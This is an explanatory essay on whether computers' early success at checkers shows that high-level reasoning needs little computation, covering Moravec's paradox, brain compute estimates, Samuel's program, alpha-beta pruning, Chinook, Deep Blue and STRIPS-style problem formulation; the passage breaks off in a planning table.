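# Does success at checkers show that high-level reasoning needs little computation?

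## The claim that reasoning needs little computation, and the objection to it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is "comparatively easy" to bring a computer up to adult level at checkers or on an intelligence test, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave this best-known version in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Rodney Brooks, who built robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) as a field, made similar remarks in the 1980s.

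Moravec was writing from laboratory experience and had told the same story in *Robots That Rove* (1984). The first AI programs played games, proved theorems and solved problems "in narrow domains nearly as well as humans", almost on the first try. Around 1965 researchers began to connect cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers than those programs had used. With luck, the new systems could find and grab a bright block on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera that Moravec programmed as a doctoral student, computed for about 15 minutes before each metre of travel and took about five hours to cross a large room.

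Moravec explained the gap by evolution. Natural selection has improved seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the large sensory and motor regions of the human brain hold the result. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and judged it "not all that intrinsically difficult". He thought people find it hard because they are bad at it. Arithmetic was his extreme example. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century computing pi by hand to 707 digits, and that every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer took a few months to compute more than a billion digits.

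An online encyclopaedia entry on Moravec's paradox once stated that reasoning "requires very little computation", while perception and movement need "enormous computational resources". Moravec's 1988 claim was much weaker. He compared two groups of tasks and reported which one researchers had managed to program. The encyclopaedia entry replaced checkers and intelligence tests with reasoning as a whole, and ease of programming with the amount of computation the machine does. This report uses "the low-computation claim" to mean that high-level reasoning in general needs very little computation. The paradox does not depend on this claim. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, restates the observation for present-day systems as a difference in what is easy or hard to train computers to do, and leaves out the amount of computation.

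Computation here means the number of elementary operations a machine carries out. Researchers of Moravec's generation rated a computer's speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The usual unit now is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A system that learns uses computation at two stages. Training compute is all the arithmetic used to build the system before it is put to work, and inference compute is the arithmetic it uses each time it handles a task. Moravec's comparisons mostly concern programs at work, and therefore inference compute.

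### Three claims under one name

In a bounded task, such as checkers or a logic puzzle, somebody has specified exactly, in advance, every possible situation, every allowed move and the test of success. In an open-ended task, such as running a small business or working out what a badly worded letter was meant to ask for, nobody has fully specified what matters, what one may do or what counts as success. Using this distinction, we can separate the idea that reasoning is easy for computers into three claims.

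- The easier-to-program claim: by the 1980s researchers had found it easier to write programs for bounded reasoning tasks than for perception and movement.
- The cheap-symbols claim: formal reasoning takes little computation once somebody has put the problem into symbols.
- The cheap-reasoning claim: high-level reasoning in general takes very little computation, open-ended tasks included.

A task that is easy to program does not necessarily need little computation, because programs that are quick to write are often slow to run. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec 1976) describes this trade-off between design time and execution efficiency. Moravec estimated that an image-processing routine written in interpreted Lisp, a convenient high-level language, would need ten to a hundred times as many machines as the same routine carefully hand-written in machine code. Nor does a task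 need very little computation just because it needs less than vision. It might need a tenth as much as vision and still be far beyond the computers of 1988.

Evidence supports the claim that reasoning over symbols needs little computation. Programs that reason this way mostly work by search, trying sequences of possible steps and comparing where they lead. One of them, EQP, ran for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory in 1996, on a computer rated at 50 MIPS, and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Five weeks at that speed comes to about 150 trillion instructions, which was modest even then for such an important result. But Herbert Robbins, who posed the conjecture, had stated it exactly, so the program did not have to work out what the question was or which facts about the world were relevant.

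### Who held which claim

In *Intelligence without representation*, the roboticist Brooks (1991) came close to claiming that reasoning needs little computation. He argued that problem solving, language and expert knowledge appeared quickly, after nearly all of evolution had passed. He inferred that they, and reason with them, are "pretty simple" once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and react. In this argument, "simple" means easy for evolution to add. Brooks did not count operations, and an ability that evolved quickly could still take a lot of computation to use.

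His conclusion and Moravec's explanation also share a large condition. Moravec wrote in 1988 that the veneer of reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" much older and more powerful sensorimotor knowledge. If that is right, the computation needed for human reasoning includes whatever the supporting layers do while a person reasons. A machine with only the veneer would have to get that support from somewhere else or reason worse without it. Moravec used the image of a thin layer to say that the layer cannot work by itself, but people quote it as though it showed that reasoning needs little computation.

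John McCarthy, another founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, was the most prominent defender of something like the claim that reasoning needs little computation, though he did not argue from robots or checkers. In an essay of May 1976, Moravec argued that existing computers were about a million times too weak to match a human nervous system, and that this shortage was distorting all of AI research. McCarthy replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), writing that present computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He thought AI lacked ideas, and saw no guarantee that the current ones would succeed even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Decades later, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004),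 Moravec recalled McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the time and repeated his joke that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that the only obstacle was a lack of computing power. McCarthy called this "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture of a thousand by a thousand points should take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, on the machine they had, and about nine hours on a newer model. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if speed were all that was missing, someone should be able to show a computer seeing one picture properly, even if very slowly.

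The calculation is evidence against the idea that only computing power was lacking. It is weaker evidence against Moravec's main point, which was about how research gets done. He had argued that more power would let people try competing schemes, compare them and improve them, just as aircraft builders learned more from flying bad aeroplanes than from designing perfect ones. Researchers learn slowly when a program takes two days to process each picture. McCarthy partly conceded this when he added that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power. The two men disagreed about how much power a sufficiently clever program would need, and neither had a way to find out.

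So the encyclopaedia's wording, read literally, credits Moravec with an opinion closer to that of the adviser he was arguing against.

Allen Newell, co-author of the Logic Theorist, one of the first programs to prove theorems, is sometimes cited as a critic of the paradox because he used the word "myth". The passage comes from Newell (1983), *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, and predates *Mind Children* by five years. It describes a split among researchers between 1955 and 1965. One camp described intelligent systems with continuous quantities and worked on recognising characters, speech and images. The other described them as programs that manipulate symbols and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. The symbolic camp saw the recognition tasks as intellectually trivial. "But just because of that", Newell wrote, a myth grew up that higher reasoning was relatively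 easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. On this view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem solving was "an add-on".

Newell rejected a generalisation about "higher reasoning functions" and, it seems, objected most to the ranking that went with it, which demoted his own life's work. He did not deny that the game programs worked or that recognition was hard, and he did not discuss amounts of computation. He had also warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of this history. Still, he gave a good reason to be careful with the claim that reasoning is easier to program. He observed that each camp's favourite tasks were the ones most easily approached with the kind of system it had adopted. When symbolic programs did well at puzzles and badly at pictures, part of the result came from how well the programs suited each task.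 We cannot tell from the record of the 1960s how much came from the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The best evidence of what Moravec himself believed about computation is a calculation he returned to for almost thirty years. It starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists and robot builders both understood roughly what it does. He set out the fullest version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

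The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one carries a signal about a small patch of the image, reporting a difference in light across space or over time; in other words, it detects an edge or a movement. The retina delivers roughly ten such sets of signals a second. Robot vision programs that do the equivalent job on video images take about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Hence:

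100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, then:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS.

That is 100 trillion instructions a second. As a rough check, Moravec compared this with the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which had, for chess purposes, about a thirtieth of this power.

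The figure is uncertain. The 100 instructions are what programmers of the time needed, and a better method might need fewer. The scaling step assumes that tissue nobody understands does about as much computation as a similar amount of tissue that people do understand. Moravec's estimates changed with his method. In the 1970s, he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about one trillion operations a second. In the 1980s, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got ten trillion. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion. He also said that the figure applied to efficient programs imitating groups of about a thousand neurons, and that it would probably be too low for simulating neurons one by one.

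Moravec's calculation estimates the computing power needed for one perceptual job and for the whole brain's work, but not for reasoning. If a hundredth of the brain's volume did the reasoning, the same method would put that hundredth at a million MIPS, about a million times the power of the computers on which AI researchers worked from 1960 to 1990. The conclusion that reasoning needs "very little computation" also requires the brain to reason so wastefully that a well-written program could do the same with a tiny fraction of the effort. Moravec did believe this of arithmetic and, to a lesser degree, of chess. EQP's five weeks of work would take a second and a half at the speed he estimated for the whole brain, which supports him as far as formal proof goes.

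He did not extend the belief to reasoning in general. In 1984 he named "common sense reasoning", alongside learning from sensory experience, among the most vexing unsolved problems on the way to true AI. In 1991 he compared people with the average computer of the day. He judged the computer a million times more powerful at arithmetic and about equal to people in "very narrow areas of rational thought", such as chess and theorem proving. He judged it a million times less capable at perception, control of movement, common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving.

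In the same 1991 essay he wrote that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense", and this is the sentence that best fits the encyclopaedia's wording. But his example of rational thinking a few lines later is chess, and further on he guessed that AI's success in imitating rational thought had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem. He expected reasoning programs to become superhuman by the 2030s, but on computers a million times as fast as those of 1991 and with a robot's model of its surroundings supplying them with tidy facts. The 1998 paper pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Social interaction takes a good deal of reasoning.

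In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) addressed the orthodox belief that existing hardware was sufficient. He granted only that it could seem plausible for reasoning, and called it preposterous for sensing. He described conscious thought as handling a few bits of problem data on the surface while billions of noisy neural signals work underneath. Reasoning programs suit tasks that people can explain step by step, but become unwieldy when programmers apply them to the deeper processes. He expected these programs to become more powerful and useful in the coming decades, but thought they would still lack "comprehensive verbal common sense", which a person needs to follow an ordinary conversation. He therefore expected a central part of high-level reasoning to stay out of reach of the programs whose successes had inspired his paradox.

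### The inference, and where it breaks

One can still argue that reasoning needs little computation, regardless of who believed it. The full argument from checkers is as follows.

1. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, computers running at about one MIPS or less played good checkers and proved theorems in logic and geometry.
2. Computers at least as fast could not see or move as well as a one-year-old.
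3. Playing checkers and proving theorems are forms of high-level reasoning.
4. What is true of the cost of checkers and theorem proving is true of high-level reasoning in general.

Therefore high-level reasoning in general needs very little computation.

The historical premises are sound enough, but the premise about perception adds no support for the conclusion. If robots had learned to walk in 1965, a checkers program would have needed just as much computation, and the evidence about reasoning would be the same. The robots' failure makes the success at checkers more surprising, which may be part of why the conclusion seems better supported than it is. Checkers also seems to involve reasoning, at least when people play it. The argument depends mainly on the last premise, which people who repeat the claim that reasoning needs little computation seldom state.

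The objection is that checkers is not a fair sample of reasoning, partly because it is a bounded task. In 1991 Moravec gave the example of a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Such a program can reason well within its domain. He did not think that simply widening the domain would solve the problem, since the programs of the time would be "overwhelmed" by the details of everyday life, where each new fact can interact with all the others. The Cyc project in Texas was then writing common-sense knowledge down as sentences of logic, and its developers expected to need more than a hundred million of them. On this objection, the fact that checkers needs little computation does not show that everyday reasoning does too.

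The objection also rests on how the sample of successes was selected. By Moravec's account, the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed near one MIPS for three decades. A reasoning task that needed a thousand MIPS could not have been among the successes of those years, however clever the programmers were. The list of things AI could do by 1988 would therefore have consisted of tasks that need little computation, whether or not that is true of reasoning in general.

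The popular form of the paradox leaves out the failures at reasoning. The machines that failed at vision also failed at common sense. In the 1980s, machines succeeded at bounded reasoning but failed at both open-ended reasoning and perception. The contrast between reasoning and perception appears only when checkers and theorem proving are treated as representative of all reasoning.

People readily take skill at checkers as a sign of general intelligence because someone who plays well can usually also read a contract, plan a holiday and explain a joke. It is a much weaker sign in a program. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper of 2026, develops the idea that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and even to mix insight and elementary error within one domain. On that view, performance in any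 single domain is a poor guide to the rest. The same problem applies to intelligence tests, which Moravec mentions alongside checkers. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, describes a growing number of systems, mostly from this century, that score well on "particular intelligence test tasks". A person's score on such a test is informative because it goes along with many other abilities, but a program written for one type of test item need not have any of them.

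Early programs also solved calculus problems and proved geometry theorems, and some came to match human experts in narrow fields. A defender might cite these successes as further evidence that reasoning needs little computation. But these tasks were also bounded, with the relevant facts and permitted steps supplied in advance, so they support only the narrower claim that manipulating symbols needs little computation. Brooks's argument from evolution would be a better defence because it does not depend on which tasks the programs could do, though it relies on an unproven link between how recently an ability evolved and how much computation it takes.

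The objection removes the support that checkers appeared to give to the claim that reasoning needs little computation, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Other reasoning tasks may still need little computation. Moravec's verdict in his 2000 essay was "We don't know". He allowed that programs with humanlike intelligence, written in some highly abstract way, might be possible on the computers of the time, as the traditionalists supposed. He also allowed that the most efficient such programs might need many times the power of those computers, and might be superhumanly difficult to devise.

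The record of successes and failures could not settle whether reasoning needs little computation. A single program that reasoned well about open-ended matters with little computation would have proved the claim, but nobody had one. Refuting it would require showing that every possible program for the job needs a lot of computation. Failed attempts cannot show that, because the right program may be one that nobody has thought of. Even the retina calculation, the most careful figure in the dispute, gives only the computation needed by the vision programs people had written, not the minimum for any vision program. McCarthy's 1976 position, that the machines were good enough but the ideas were not, was compatible with every success and failure up to that date. He did not base it on checkers, so refuting the argument from checkers does not refute his position.

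## How a checkers program plays well with little computation

Two people play checkers, or draughts, on the 32 dark squares of a chessboard, with twelve pieces each. An ordinary piece, called a man, moves one square diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. Players capture by jumping over an enemy piece and must jump whenever they can. A player with no legal move loses.

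In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described the design that most game programs still follow. One routine lists the legal moves, a search tries them out several turns ahead, and a formula scores the positions where the search stops. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program of this kind running by 1952, and by 1955 he had one that learned from its games.

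### The board and the moves

The program in Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) stored the whole board in four machine words, the 36-bit units in which the IBM 704 computer held its data. Each word was a row of ones and zeros with one place for each square. Each player had one word marking the pieces that could move up the board and another marking those that could move down it, so a king appeared in both.

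Samuel numbered the squares so that a step up and to the right always adds 4 to the square's number, and a step up and to the left always adds 5. To find every piece that can step up and to the right, the program takes a word with a 1 for each empty square and shifts it four places. Each 1 now marks a square from which a piece could make that step into an empty square. The program then keeps only the 1s that line up with the player's pieces. This takes four instructions, however many pieces there are.

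Finding all the moves in a position took 2.6 milliseconds on the 704. Making one move and working out the new position took another 1.5 milliseconds. If any jump was available, the program considered only jumps, because the rules require a player to jump when possible.

### Passing scores back up the tree

A program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. So a program looks only a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. A ply is one move by one player, so a search that considers the machine's move and the opponent's reply is two plies deep.

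High scores are good for the program, but it can't just head for the highest score it sees, because it would need the opponent's help to get there. Under the minimax rule, the program assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, and on its own turns it takes the move with the highest. Here is an example with invented scores, in which the program has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each.

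| Machine's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +3 | +5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +6 | −2 | −2 |

The highest score in the table is +6, under C, but the opponent would answer C with reply 3 and leave the machine at −2. The machine therefore plays A, which guarantees it at least +1. In a deeper tree, the program works back one level at a time to the current position, taking the lowest score at the opponent's turns and the highest at its own.

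### Skipping branches

Most of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program examines A first and finds that it guarantees +1. The first reply to B scores −1, so B is worth at most −1 and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C scores 0, so C is worth at most 0 and the program skips the rest there too. C's exact value is still unknown, but it can't change the choice. The program has chosen the same move after scoring five positions instead of nine.

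This is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the best score the program can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to. As soon as a position's score is certain to fall outside the range between them, the program drops the position. Pruning never changes the result of the search, but how much computation it saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program in the example examines C first, then B, then A, each move is better than the one before, and it has to score all nine positions.

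The number of choices at each step is the branching factor, b. A full search to a depth of d plies scores b^d end positions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Michael Levin pointed out in 1961 that alpha-beta needs far fewer if it always tries the best move first:

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round half the depth up in one term and down in the other. With three moves per position and a depth of four plies, a full search scores 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 end positions, and a search with perfect pruning scores 9 + 9 − 1 = 17.

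The 17 end positions come from two proofs. To prove that the machine can get at least a certain score, the search needs only one good move at each of the machine's turns but must check every reply at the opponent's turns, which makes 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 end positions. To prove that the machine can't get more, the search must check every move at the machine's turns but needs only one good reply at each of the opponent's turns, which makes 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9. Both proofs include the end position that follows from best play on both sides, so the total is 17.

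For deep searches, the formula means that perfect pruning cuts the branching factor to about its square root, which doubles the depth a program can search with the same work. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) gives figures for checkers, where a position without captures has about eight possible moves. Samuel's program could look about ten plies ahead by scoring 66,000 positions, which took about five minutes. Without pruning, the same depth would need about a billion positions and more than a thousand hours.

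Perfect pruning would require the program to know the best moves before searching for them, so real programs rely on good guesses. Samuel's program first ran a quick, shallow search and used the results to decide which moves to try first. Samuel estimated that checkers has a natural branching factor of about 6, allowing for compulsory jumps. Alpha-beta pruning alone reduced it to about 4, and adding the best move ordering he found reduced it to 2.6.

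Later programs search one ply deep, then two, then three, and start each round with the best move from the round before. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues tested three such tournament programs, including Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta. When some move would let Chinook stop searching a position early, the first move it tried did so about nine times in ten or more. Chinook also kept a table of positions it had already searched, since the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position. At a depth of 15 plies, taking these repeats into account cut the smallest possible checkers search by a factor of nine.

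Checkers also needs less computation because a position usually offers few legal moves. Plaat and colleagues put the average branching factor at 3 for checkers, 10 for Othello and 35 for chess. With perfect pruning, a ten-ply search examines 485 end positions at a branching factor of 3 and about 105 million at 35. The branching factor in checkers is low partly because a player must capture when possible, which often leaves only one or two legal moves.

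### Scoring the positions where the search stops

An evaluation function scores a position without searching further. Shannon's example for chess added up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon offered it only as an illustration, and said that counterexamples could probably be found to any principle of chess.

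Samuel's function for checkers started with the difference in pieces, counting a king as one and a half men. To this it added 16 other measurements, chosen from a list of 38, each multiplied by a weight:

score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t is a measurement, such as how well a player controls the centre or guards the back row, and each w is its weight. Scoring one position this way took 7.5 milliseconds, longer than finding the moves and making one of them combined.

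A score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces is misleading, because one side is briefly ahead. Samuel's program therefore looked at least three plies ahead and continued wherever a jump or an exchange was in progress, up to a limit of 20 plies. Chess programs do the same with captures. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports an early measurement in which following captures to their end was worth as much as four extra plies of ordinary search. Following captures multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more plies could multiply it by a thousand.

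Samuel did not know what the weights should be, so he had the program find them by playing against itself in two roles, Alpha and Beta. The method relies on a score being more trustworthy after looking ahead than before. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the board at its previous turn with the score it now got by searching. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so Alpha raised the weights of the terms that had counted in its favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. If the new score was lower, it did the opposite.

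Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had received three black marks for losing, the program set the weight of its leading term to zero to get it unstuck. It also replaced the terms that seemed least useful with others from the reserve list.

Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term himself and did not let the program alter it. He noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. Learning improved the program's judgement of positions, but Samuel had to set the goal.

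In a first series of 28 games, Samuel's program went from playing extremely poorly to being what he reported as "a better-than-average player". It was good in the middle of the game but weak in the openings, and it still could not win with two kings against one king in a corner. Samuel wrote that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. In 1967 he described himself as not a very good checkers player, so this standard is lower than it sounds.

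Samuel also tried a version of the program that simply memorised about 53,000 positions with their scores and looked them up in later games. It learned to open well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many stored positions to improve its middle game significantly.

### How strong Samuel's program was

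The 704 performed about 42,000 operations a second, according to *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*. This is close to Samuel's own timing of one of his routines, which ran 16 instructions in 408 millionths of a second, or about 39,000 a second. That is roughly 0.04 MIPS, much less than the "good fraction of a MIPS" that Moravec attributed to the machine. Samuel usually allowed about 30 seconds for a move, so each move took around 1.2 million instructions, enough to examine two or three thousand positions. By Moravec's estimate, the retina does that much work in about a thousandth of a second.

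The program is famous for a game it won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, and Moravec repeated the championship claim in 1998. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a less flattering account from a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project. Schaeffer wrote that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, that no recognised master had ever won it, and that Nealey had built his reputation by beating local players.

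The game was poorly played. Schaeffer checked it with Chinook and found it even until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave up the last man guarding his back row. Samuel's program later made a blunder that would have allowed a draw, but Nealey missed it. He won the rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

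Schaeffer had reason to want the record corrected, because when he applied for money to study checkers, an official of the Canadian funding agency asked him whether Samuel had already solved the game thirty years earlier. But Samuel claimed no more for his program than Schaeffer did. He wrote in 1967 that it was still "unable to outplay checker masters", and reported that the world champion had beaten it in all four of their postal games in 1965.

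Evidence from the 1960s indicates that a computer running well below one MIPS could beat most casual players at checkers, but it doesn't show that such a machine could play at expert level.

### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Expert play came thirty years later, on much faster computers. The Chinook project, begun in 1989, aimed to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their match in 1992. In the 1994 rematch he withdrew because of illness after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook. By 1996 the program was much stronger than any human player.

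The 1994 version ran on 16 processors at 150 megahertz. If each processor completed one instruction per clock cycle, the machine ran at 2,400 MIPS, about 60,000 times the speed of Samuel's 704. That is still about 1/40,000 of Moravec's figure for the brain, so by that measure even superhuman checkers needs little computation.

In 1992 Chinook searched at least 19 plies ahead, and its makers were finding that searching deeper brought little further improvement, so they worked on its knowledge of the game instead. About half of the worst errors in its evaluations came from one kind of trap, in which a player gives up one piece to capture two. Searching for the trap in every position would have been too slow, so the team worked out in advance whether it was present in each of eight million possible patterns and stored each answer as a single bit, in a table of one megabyte. Together with two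 simpler patterns, the table removed about three quarters of the major errors.

The team then set out to prove how checkers ends when neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported that the game is a draw. Their program has a strategy that never loses with either colour. They did not have to examine most of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

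They worked from both ends of the game. Going backward, they worked out whether every position with one piece on the board was a win, a loss or a draw, then did the same for two pieces, and so on up to ten. They compressed the resulting database of 39 trillion positions into 237 gigabytes. Going forward, a managing program built up the proof from the start of the game and sent unresolved positions to other computers to search. Since captures are compulsory, the lines of play soon got down to ten pieces and reached a position in the database. The stored proof has about 10 million positions, each representing a search of about 10 million more, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴, or one for every five million positions in the game.

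Schaeffer and colleagues estimated, on very optimistic assumptions, that without the database a perfectly pruned search from the opening would have covered about 10²¹ positions, ten million times as many as with it.

The project took 18 years, including a break of about five years after 1996, when the problem still looked too hard. At its peak in 1992, it used more than 200 processors at once, and in its last year about 50 computers ran continuously. The database of positions with up to eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time but a month in 2001, in large part because of faster hardware.

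Samuel's program examined a few thousand positions to find a decent move, while proving the result of checkers took about 10¹⁴. Being certain of the result takes vastly more computation than playing well.

### Deep Blue and later chess engines

Chess has the same kind of rules as checkers but many more legal moves in a typical position, and the first machine to play it at world championship level needed enormous computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, had 480 chips built only to play chess and examined 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for each move.

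Moravec converted this into ordinary computing power. Chess programs on general-purpose computers took about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, hence:

200,000,000 positions × 16,000 instructions = 3,200,000,000,000 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS.

This gave Moravec his figure of one thirtieth of the brain's power. Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position, which comes to 8 million MIPS, or about a twelfth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Even on the lower figure, each of Deep Blue's moves took about 500 million times as much computation as a move by Samuel's checkers program. Chess is as fully specified as checkers, so a fully specified task can still need a lot of computation.

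Moravec thought Deep Blue's match against Kasparov supported his estimate of the brain's computing power, since Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible. The calculation also assumes that chess at that level requires about as much computation as Deep Blue used.

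Later chess programs played well with far less computation than Deep Blue. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone with a 528-megahertz processor, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its opponents were well below Kasparov's standard, but its results were those of a player in the world's top rank. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. That left about 26,000 clock cycles for each position, in the same range as Moravec's and Hsu's figures for Deep Blue. The program used less computation overall by examining far fewer positions, which was possible because it judged them better and dropped unpromising lines sooner. Much of the improvement came from software, whereas Hsu had suggested in 1999 that a faster chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

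In 2020 Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, replaced much of its hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it. Stockfish runs on an ordinary computer and plays far better than any human.

Examining fewer positions does not always mean less computation, because each position may take more. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second, a hundred-millionth of Deep Blue's. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, and Kasparov used all of that power, his brain executed 50 trillion instructions per position. A program can likewise replace search with a more elaborate evaluation function and do more arithmetic in total. Chess engines came to need little computation because their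 programmers found evaluations that were both better and quick to compute.

### What the game supplies free

All of these programs, from Samuel's to Stockfish, start with four things that they do not have to compute or discover:

- A complete state. Four machine words hold a whole checkers position. Chess needs a little more: Shannon listed the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. For simplicity he left out the rule that a position occurring three times is a draw. Repetition can also lead to a draw in checkers, so in both games a program that is to detect such draws needs a record of the earlier positions as well. That record is also exact, and neither player can hide anything.
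- Exact rules. The program can work out exactly which position follows from a move, and can do so as reliably 20 plies ahead as one. Samuel gave this as a reason for choosing a game, and added that many problems "of economic importance" do not have definite, known rules.
- A short list of moves. A checkers player usually has eight or fewer, and often only one when there is a capture to make. The list is complete, so the program never misses a good move because nobody thought of it.
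- A certain result. A player who cannot move has lost, and no one can dispute it. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1960, called a problem well-defined if it comes with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. In checkers one player's win is also exactly the other's loss, so a single number can describe a position for both of them, and minimax needs nothing else to compare two lines of play.

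## Who turns a problem into symbols a program can search

The rules of checkers specify the squares, pieces and legal moves. Most problems come with no such list, so before a program can search for a solution, somebody has to decide which objects and properties matter, what actions are possible and what counts as success. Researchers call this problem formulation, and they did it by hand for almost all the early reasoning programs.

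### The monkey and the bananas

AI researchers have long used a puzzle about a monkey and bananas to demonstrate classical planners, programs that find a sequence of actions from an exact description of the starting state, the available actions and the goal. In the puzzle, a monkey is in a room with a box and a bunch of bananas hanging from the ceiling, too high to reach. To get the bananas, the monkey has to push the box under them and climb on it.

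The best-known early planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nils Nilsson and Richard Fikes designed for a robot. Narayanan noted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that Moravec praised STRIPS in *Mind Children* right after his remark about the veneer of thought, so it is a good example of what Moravec meant by reasoning. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) wrote in *STRIPS* that the designer of such a program must first decide how to represent the world. They observed that a simple table or list will usually do for a puzzle or a game, but a robot needs many facts about itself, the objects around it and the spaces between them.

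To put the monkey's problem into this form, the researcher names three places: A, where the monkey starts, B, under the bananas, and C, where the box is. The starting state is a list of four facts:

At(A), Level(low), BoxAt(C), BananasAt(B)

The goal is a single fact, Have(bananas). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the monkey can do it, and effects, which are the facts the action makes true or false. X and Y stand for any of the three places.

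| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move(X, Y) | At(X), Level(low) | At(Y) | At(X) |
| MoveBox(X, Y) | At(X), BoxAt(X), Level(low) | At(Y), BoxAt(Y) | At(X), BoxAt(X) |
| ClimbUp(X) | At(X), BoxAt(X), Level(low) | Level(high) | Level(low) |
| ClimbDown(X) | At(X), BoxAt(X), Level(high) | Level(low) | Level(high) |
| TakeBananas(X) | At(X), BananasAt(X), Level(high) | Have(bananas) | nothing |

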